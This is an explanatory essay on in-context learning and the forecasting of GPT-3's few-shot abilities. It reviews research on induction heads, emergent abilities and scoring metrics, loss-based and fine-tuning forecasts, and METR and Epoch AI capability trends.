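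"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, so a higher score means the model gains more from the extra context. In models with at least two layers, this score rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which for a large model is the first 1 or 2%. Induction heads formed in the same period, and both changes were large enough to make a visible bump in the loss curve.

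One-layer models never showed the improvement in in-context learning, which fits the idea that it depends on induction heads, since these need two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that induction heads could form in one layer, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers took away almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the only evidence is that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, and this timing is rough because each model had only about 15 saved versions.

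GPT-2 has induction heads too. Tom Lieberum, a student who checked public models for them, reported a likely one in the largest GPT-2. When he repeated a paragraph, this head attended from almost every word to the word that had followed it the first time.

### Why the score stayed constant while few-shot accuracy rose

After the jump, the score was about 0.4 nats for every model with two or more layers, from tiny ones to one with 13 billion parameters. This seems to contradict the GPT-3 paper, in which the benefit of examples grew with model size.

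Part of the explanation is that the score measures only the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's loss falls from 3.5 nats to 3.1 between those tokens, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both score 0.4, but the large model has the lower loss at both positions and has reduced its loss by a larger percentage. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. They suggest that large models know more about the world and so need less context. This agrees with the January 2020 finding that larger models' loss fell faster over the early tokens.

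Like that earlier measurement, the score averages over many kinds of improvement, so a model can become much better at picking up tasks from examples while the score changes little.

A third reason is that few-shot accuracy may depend on heads other than induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which build an internal representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads rank highly as both kinds, so the researchers removed heads of one kind while keeping those that also ranked highly as the other, and found that function-vector heads drive few-shot accuracy. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yin and Steinhardt also showed that function-vector heads develop out of induction heads as training continues.

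Both results could be true if copying appears early in a model of any size and the machinery for tasks develops from it later. This explanation still needs evidence that larger models develop better function-vector heads, which removing heads from a model cannot provide by itself.

### How in-context learning forms

In-context learning can appear suddenly during the training of one model, or between a smaller model and a larger one. Olsson and colleagues found a jump during training, at about the same time in models of many sizes. This jump cannot explain why GPT-3 did things that a 13-billion-parameter model could not, since both would have passed through it early in training.

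Recent work has begun to make the jump during training predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified Transformer on a minimal task. Changes along only three directions in the model's parameter space accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the training time this took grew with the square of the context length. The model is much simpler than GPT-3, so the same formula may not hold for GPT-3.

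*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found no consistent relationship between how early induction heads form and a model's final loss.

Niu and colleagues ran the broadest test on ordinary text, using Pythia, a public series of models with versions saved throughout training. They gave the models six tasks, four of them built from random tokens. In one of those four, each example showed a short list of tokens and then repeated the token from a fixed position, and the model had to do the same with a new list. The fifth task was word-by-word translation, and the sixth swapped the capitals of two countries and asked for one of them.

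Ability on the complex tasks grew gradually and predictably during training, while ability on the easy pattern tasks seemed to appear abruptly. Niu and colleagues caution that the saved versions of the model may have been too far apart in training to show the intermediate steps. They also tracked how many dimensions of the model's internal state carried the answer. That number rose and then declined in a regular way, even on tasks where accuracy jumped.

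Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found another early sign. In their test, a model can either copy a nearby example or follow a rule that it can find only by combining information from across the prompt. Models began to prioritize the relevant parts of the prompt long before their accuracy rose above guessing, a change that a test scoring only right and wrong answers would have missed.

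These two studies make it more plausible that someone could have detected the growth of few-shot learning before it affected scores. But both measured that growth during the training of models whose abilities researchers already knew about. Neither predicted the abilities of a larger model that had not yet been trained, as a forecaster in early 2020 needed to do.

### Whether it counts as learning

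Niu and colleagues also tested the claim that models merely repeat patterns from their training data. The models could follow patterns made of random tokens, which are very unlikely to have occurred in training, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens. Their in-context learning was therefore less general than a symbolic rule such as "repeat whatever came next last time", which would work equally well for every token.

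Theorists have found a similar puzzle. Suppose that a model trains on prompts that all multiply numbers by 3 or by 5. It then gets a prompt in which 2 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 20, and must predict what 3 becomes. A model that only recognises its training tasks will answer 9 or 15, or something between them. A model that learns from the examples will answer 12. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that pure recognition is the best strategy for the training prompts, because they all use training tasks. The paper calls it "rather paradoxical" that models nevertheless handle new tasks.

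They studied a more general version of this problem and found that kernel regression, a simple method that does not learn new features, picks up the solution in stages as its training data grows. Xie and colleagues got the opposite result on new tasks with their artificial language, but its new concepts were random, whereas a multiplier of 4 lies on the same scale as 3 and 5. Success on a new task probably depends on how closely it resembles the old ones, so tasks can be more or less new.

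The prompts people write often call for both abilities. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that a model is learning if it reads a truly new definition and then uses it correctly. GPT-3 did this with invented words such as "Burringo", but it also relied on knowing from its training text how definitions and sentences work. Giving Marie Curie's nationality, in contrast, requires no new knowledge. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines whether a model can do this kind of recall after ordinary pre-training or needs fine-tuning first. GPT-3 answered the Curie question correctly, which shows that ordinary pre-training is enough in at least some cases.

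Models also differ in which strategy they tend to use. Of the 17 that Yang and colleagues tested, about a third tended to copy the nearby example, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest tended to give the answer that followed the rule. Models that followed the rule were more accurate. Further training could change this tendency, as it had changed GPT-2's use of examples in 2021. A model's few-shot score therefore reflects its training as well as its size.

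*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that in-context learning is a mathematical consequence of predicting text well, "not an exotic emergent property". Text contains long-range patterns, so a model with a low enough loss must use earlier tokens to predict later ones. This is a good reason to expect some in-context learning from any good language model, including GPT-2.

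The argument is less informative about GPT-3's scores. According to the paper, how well a model uses context on one task depends on all the tasks and patterns in its training data, and nobody could list those for GPT-3. The argument also appeared five years after the result. The networks with equal loss but different in-context accuracy show that low loss alone does not determine how a model will handle prompts unlike its training text. A 2026 review, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still calls in-context learning "poorly understood".

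### What GPT-2 could and could not do

GPT-2 could already recognise tasks from examples, though weakly. OpenAI had relied on this ability when it put translation pairs in GPT-2's prompts. The later tests of GPT-2 Large found that it added about 3 points on classification, 8 or 9 on inference, and nothing on question answering. GPT-2 also seems to have had induction heads, the simplest known mechanism for using earlier text. So in-context learning did not first appear at GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

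There is little evidence that GPT-2 could learn a new relationship between inputs and answers. Even after training designed to make it use examples, random answers in those examples barely affected its performance. The GPT-3 models closest to it in size made little use of arbitrary labels, however many examples they had, and rarely solved the word puzzles with inserted characters. The largest GPT-3 model learned arbitrary labels well and solved most of those puzzles, but it could not override the labels' usual meaning when the examples flipped them.

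The evidence does not show where between these sizes task learning became substantial. Pan and colleagues tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the other model families they tested improved over a range of sizes rather than at one threshold. GPT-2 may have had early traces of task learning that accuracy tests miss, like those Yang and colleagues found in partly trained models. The most defensible description is that GPT-3 greatly strengthened one ability GPT-2 had and made a second, task learning, useful when it had been too weak in smaller models for anyone to notice.

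## 2022 to 2026: predicting task scores from loss

Forecasters can't predict a model's score just from knowing that larger models make better use of examples. In 2022, researchers introduced the term "emergent abilities" for abilities whose scores seemed impossible to forecast from smaller models. Researchers have since argued about how many of these abilities appear as suddenly as they seem to on charts, and have developed several ways to predict them.

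### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3's three-digit addition as its first example of an ability that appears abruptly while loss improves smoothly. The paper came from a team at Anthropic that included Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who had helped develop GPT-3. The team compared predicting task scores to predicting the weather, which is harder for one day than for a season. A single task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so its score can rise quickly while the average loss hardly changes.

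Their other examples came from Google and DeepMind. Google's models got only slightly better at writing correct programs as they grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, where they succeeded 6% of the time. A model about twice as large succeeded 13% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, and the model with 280 billion scored 60%. The DeepMind example is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because those sizes are more than forty times apart and scores could have risen steadily between them.

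Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. They listed the smallest model known to show each ability:

| Few-shot ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 series | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
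| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| WiC (word meanings) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

WiC shows how hard such changes are to foresee. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because the model processes text only from left to right. PaLM processes text the same way, but it beat chance once Google made it large enough. Even with all of GPT-3's scores, its developers could not tell that more scale would fix this failure.

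An ability can emerge at different sizes in different model families, so the sizes in the table are not fixed. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, on which GPT-3 was near chance but a smaller PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, was not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. Whether an ability is called emergent also depends on which models people have tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which people used only large models and so never learned how small ones perform.

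### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, then:

chance of a right answer = p^L

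For a four-token answer this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.2 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look more sudden. A model that gets 0.2% of answers right will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it appears unable to do the task at all.

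Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two examples in the prompt. Scores on the longer answers jumped with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

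They then looked at the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option has the highest probability. On tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

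The same formula can be run backwards on the three-digit addition scores in the GPT-3 paper. If every answer had four digits and each digit were an independent chance, the scores would imply:

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied chance for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.2% | 21% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.6% | 28% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.8% | 30% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 54% |
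| 175 billion | 80.4% | 95% |

The leap from 8% to 80% now looks ordinary, at about 11 points per doubling of model size, less than half the rate of the step before it. That earlier step, from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters, still stands out, with a gain of 23 points in a single doubling after almost none in the previous two. The calculation is rough, because digits are not independent and some sums have only three of them, but using three digits gives a similar pattern. So all-or-nothing scoring may explain why GPT-3 itself seemed to leap ahead, but not why improvement began so sharply at 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen that sharp change, because OpenAI then offered the public no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

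### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because it did not help them predict the size at which scores would start to rise.

Later researchers found jumps under smoother scoring rules too. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, because other studies found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and inside the networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same time. Much of this evidence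 comes from following one model through training, so it does not show that abilities jump from one model size to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves written that some emergent abilities might be real.

There is also the practical objection that someone who needs a sum done can't use an answer with three of its four digits correct, so they still experience a jump. Smoother scoring helps only if it lets a forecaster predict that jump. In the invented example, someone who knew that the chance per token would reach 0.95 could calculate the 81% in advance. In the GPT-3 series, however, the implied chance per digit was almost flat from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, so it would have given no warning.

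Smoother scoring doesn't always make a score predictable, either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five model families and twelve benchmarks to study what happens to a model's predictions as researchers turn them into multiple-choice scores. In an invented example, a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the best wrong option 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it gets the question wrong.

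Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options. On ARC's harder science questions, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing by the total probability of all the options reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did not restore the correlation, although it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. These figures are for single questions. A total over hundreds of questions is steadier because some of the fluctuations cancel out.

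### Models with the same loss

In his 2020 extrapolation, Finnveden assumed that two models with the same loss do about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested this with OPT, a series of Meta models that span GPT-3's range of sizes and were also trained on 300 billion tokens. They took versions of six OPT models saved during training and gave each version 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two examples in the prompt.

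The curves of average accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped for models of different sizes. A small model late in training did about as well as a large one that had reached the same perplexity earlier. This suggests that GPT-3's few-shot performance depended on its low loss, and that its size mattered because it made that loss achievable.

The pattern varied between tasks. On six "breakthrough" tasks, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1 nats. At that point, the probabilities of right and wrong answers, which had been rising together, had also begun to diverge in the larger models. Performance on even these tasks improved fairly smoothly across the saved versions of the models, but Xia and colleagues said the curve for any one task was still hard to predict. All their models were trained on the same data, and they warned that the link with perplexity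 might be weaker across models with different data or designs.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss again got about the same scores. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then rose.

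The probability of the right answer on the exam questions showed the same threshold, so right-or-wrong marking had not caused the threshold. Du and colleagues suggested that these four tests were harder. They proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, which would explain why LLaMA-13B, a later model with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

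The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to the text and tokens Du and colleagues used, so it cannot be compared with GPT-3's loss of about 1.73. More importantly, they could find it only because some of their models had crossed it. They also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and none showed an upward trend on the four harder tests. Someone with only those models would have had no reason to pick 2.2 rather than 2.0 or 1.5.

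### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made one of the few forecasts that were both specific and written down in advance. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It registered the HumanEval forecast before training finished, using only information from before training began.

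For HumanEval, OpenAI used the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × (compute)^−k

The logarithm makes progress visible long before a model is useful. Solving a problem once in 1,000 tries instead of once in 10,000 counts as real progress. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

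Predicting the result beforehand was a harder test than fitting a curve afterwards, but OpenAI made it easier in two ways. The formula covered only problems that every model, including the smallest, could solve at least once in many attempts, so it left out any ability that small models lacked completely. It also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the percentage of problems solved. A model that passes one problem 1% of the time and another every time has the same average as a model that passes both 10% of the time, but the first model succeeds about five times as often.

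OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as a contrasting case. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Fine-tuning small models to foresee a jump

A forecaster needs another kind of evidence when every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found some by training small models on the task itself. Fine-tuning made the jump appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker ones still. Their method has three steps:

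1. Fine-tune small models on different amounts of data from the task, and find the loss at which scores begin to rise for each amount.
2. Fit a curve to how that loss changes with the amount of data.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to succeed from prompting alone.

Snell and colleagues used saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to make the forecasts and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method could look:

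| Benchmark | Compute needed for the jump, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is useful, but Snell and colleagues said its range was far smaller than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast. The allowance of 0.1 nats is also generous, because under OpenAI's January 2020 equation, cutting the loss by that much near GPT-3's level takes about three times as much compute.

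They also made a forecast that nobody could check at the time. Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved the difficult programming problems in APPS, even at 70 billion parameters. The method predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would start solving them at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

### How often score forecasts work

Most of these studies cover a few chosen tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the approach works across 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had found a reliable link between loss and average scores. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved along a smooth curve that a forecaster could have extended. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

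The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested on the conversational questions of CoQA. They used the same models and CoQA scores each time but measured loss on different text. With loss measured on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner, but with loss measured on computer code, the C4 models did.

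A trend from one laboratory did not always hold in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two groups' results. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps because the groups had offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's models only because their losses were too similar. Some apparent failures may therefore come from weak experiments. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods could overcome some of these difficulties.

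Several studies from 2026 report more success. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted task results against loss and found that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve. For tests on which small models score near zero, such as TriviaQA and HumanEval, it measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For five easier tests, including LAMBADA, it averaged the accuracy. Both choices help explain why the curve was so clean. Averaging hides individual tasks that depart from the trend, and a forecast of the correct answer's probability still has to be converted into a score.

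*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its account, the training data determines a curve relating each ability to loss, and a model's loss determines its place on that curve. Models with the same loss had similar abilities even when the researchers randomly varied the models' designs, as long as the mixture of training data stayed the same. But the curves differed greatly between tasks, and some were neither smooth nor always rising. So even if loss determines a score, a forecaster may not know what the curve looks like at lower losses.

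*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public models instead of relying on a simple formula to fit every task. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, rather than its average loss. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on kinds of models and tasks it was not trained on. This is the most impressive result of the group, but the average error can be small because most scores change slowly. It does not measure how well the network predicts the rare score that jumps after staying flat.

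Other work is more cautious. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, as Xie and colleagues found with their small networks in 2021. It adds that forecasting loss on a task's answers, instead of accuracy, leaves open whether that loss tracks the performance people care about. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that forecasts of task scores have been much noisier than forecasts of loss. It also notes that training a model to follow instructions after pre-training can change its scores a lot without changing its pre-training compute. This affects forecasts for nearly every model people use now, though not for the original GPT-3, which had no such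 training.

### What these methods would have predicted in early 2020

Some of these methods can be tried on GPT-3 itself, using the smaller models in its series. The forecasts below use only the few-shot scores of the smallest model and the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is the closest in size to GPT-2. The first forecast plots the two scores against the logarithm of model size and extends a straight line through them. The others apply OpenAI's HumanEval formula to each test's overall score instead of the pass rates on individual problems.

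| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | Forecast for 175 billion | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tests other than arithmetic | 33.0% | 43.2% | 65% | 59.7% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 32.1% | 83% | 71.2% |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0% | 4.5% | 15% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% | 80.4% |

The first two forecasts are somewhat too high, and the last two are useless. The three-digit scores are based on few correct answers (0.2% is about 4 problems out of 2,000), but better measurement would probably not have helped much, since accuracy on three-digit addition was still below 1% at 6.7 billion parameters. A forecaster in early 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's average score fairly well but been completely wrong about the arithmetic that surprised people most.

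The January 2020 equations predicted GPT-3's loss, but loss thresholds would not have helped predict its task scores. No publicly known language model had yet reached that loss, so there was no record of what a model could do at that level.

Fine-tuning might have done better. Three-digit addition first rose clearly above zero in the 13-billion-parameter model. If the method can look ahead by a factor of four in compute, a model of about 3 billion parameters, trained on as much text, would have been enough to predict that rise. GPT-2 was too small, but companies had already trained larger language models by early 2020. Even then, forecasters could have predicted only where scores would begin to rise, not that GPT-3 would reach 80%. Predicting an ability that first appeared at GPT-3's full size, such as five-digit addition, would have required a model of more than 40 billion parameters, over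 twice the size of any dense language model at the time.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

All these methods require an existing test. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's HumanEval scores because HumanEval already existed, and Snell and colleagues' method needs enough examples of a task to fine-tune a model on it. In early 2020, few people were asking how much examples in a prompt improve a model's performance.

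Results from small models could have partly predicted how much GPT-3 would gain from examples. Across 41 tests in the GPT-3 paper, examples added 1.8 points to the average score of the smallest model and 4.2 points to that of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A straight line through those gains predicts about 9 points for GPT-3, but the actual gain was 14.8. The forecast would have been too low, but it would have correctly shown that larger models benefit more from examples. In this sense, the new ability to learn from examples was easier to forecast than the arithmetic scores, if someone had thought to measure it.

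Ganguli and colleagues also describe a source of surprise separate from abrupt jumps. A language model accepts any text as input, so some of its abilities stay unknown until a user tries the right prompt. They tested language models on recommending products, which developers normally build specialised systems to do, and were surprised that larger models did it better. They also describe *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

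Larger collections of tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks models still fail are the best candidates for what will emerge next, and they counted dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Developers can use such a list to decide what to keep testing, but not to predict which task will come first, and it includes only failures that somebody has thought to look for.

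## 2025 and 2026: where GPT-3 sits on longer trends

Since 2020, researchers have built measures that track AI models over many years, and one of them goes back to GPT-2. It can show whether GPT-3 is above the trend that later models follow, although forecasters in 2020 didn't have it.

### METR's time horizon

The measure comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

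chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%, so a model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. If h is 9 seconds and β is 1 (an illustrative value), the model succeeds on 75% of 3-second tasks, 25% of 27-second tasks and 10% of 81-second tasks.

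METR put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and GPT-3's at about 9 seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across all the leading models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The pace between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was almost the same:

```
time between announcements = 469 days
doublings                  = log2(9 / 2) ≈ 2.17
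doubling time              = 469 / 2.17 ≈ 216 days
```

Starting from GPT-2's 2 seconds, the 207-day trend gives 9.6 seconds for May 2020, which puts GPT-3 about three weeks behind the trend. The three-week figure is more precise than the data allow, since rounding alone could put the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-3 between about 176 and 266 days. But any GPT-3 horizon between 8 and 14 seconds would have kept that doubling time within METR's confidence interval.

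AI Impacts' ten-year mark for a moderate discontinuity would be very hard to reach on a trend this fast. Ten years of progress on it is nearly 18 doublings, so to reach the mark, GPT-3 would have needed to complete tasks that take people more than three months of full-time work.

METR revised its figures in early 2026, after adding newer models and changing its method. According to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, the estimated doubling time since 2019 fell from 195.8 days to 182.7, and the estimate since 2023 fell to 122.6. If the 2025 values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are kept, the 182.7-day trend gives a time horizon of about 12 seconds for May 2020, which puts GPT-3 two or three months behind the trend. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was much slower than recent progress.

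### How far to trust the early points

The values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because the other tasks, which take at least a minute, were too hard to tell early models apart. In one task, the model must pick the shell script from four files. The right answer is "run.sh", and the other options include "run.txt". A model that chose at random would get a quarter of such questions right, so GPT-2's value of 2 seconds may partly reflect guessing.

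Success rates also change abruptly between these short tasks and the longer ones, which suggests that the two sets differ in more than length. As a check, Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks and found that the trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the longer-term trend, though about 20% faster. This check supports the slope of the line but can't confirm where GPT-3 falls on it.

The chart's GPT-3 result also comes from a substitute, davinci-002, which METR tested because OpenAI had withdrawn the model it described in 2020. OpenAI advertised davinci-002 as equivalent, and METR plotted it at GPT-3's release date. If davinci-002 is better than the original, GPT-3's true horizon was shorter and further below the trend.

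A more basic problem is that GPT-3 is only the second point in METR's data. Identifying a break in a trend requires an earlier slope for comparison, and one earlier model isn't enough to establish one. The line through GPT-3 comes mostly from models released after it, so it would look much the same if GPT-3 had begun a period of faster progress. METR's data show that GPT-3 was not a brief leap ahead of what followed, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it broke with progress before 2019.

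Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship was close to linear elsewhere, so this problem affects comparisons with later models more than the step from 2 seconds to 9.

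Finally, the tasks measure software work, whereas GPT-3 became famous for the range of things it could do with a few examples. A model could gain that range and still be on trend at tasks such as identifying a shell script. METR also designed the measure after seeing five years of progress since GPT-3, and chose tasks that could place old and new models on one scale. Nobody in 2019 had reason to forecast GPT-3's time horizon, and a correct forecast would not have mentioned few-shot learning.

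### Epoch AI's index and the break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The data start with GPT-3's successor, GPT-3.5, which the report dates to March 2022, so they can't show where GPT-3 sits on the trend. The report is still useful because it tests for a break in the trend more carefully than most of the arguments about GPT-3 did.

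Epoch AI took four measures of AI ability: its own index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. It tested eight kinds of curve on each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months of results, added another model to the data, and repeated the process. It counted the curve with the smallest prediction errors as the best, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly.

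Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines predicted these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward a model for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

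The break came in 2024, four years after GPT-3. METR's data are consistent with this, since o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would explain. The test could not have found a break at GPT-3 even if the index had covered that period, because each curve needs at least four or five earlier points.

A break in the industry-wide record can also come from one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued in a late 2026 comment that the 2024 break was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. If this is right, each company sped up once, when it began using the new training on a large scale, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. GPT-3 raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI made both pre-2021 models in METR's record.

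### OpenAI's record of loss

The surprise in 2026 came from the loss, which had been so predictable in 2020. On 22 November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity, another name for loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model after pre-training, before any further training. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The record starts too late to include GPT-3.

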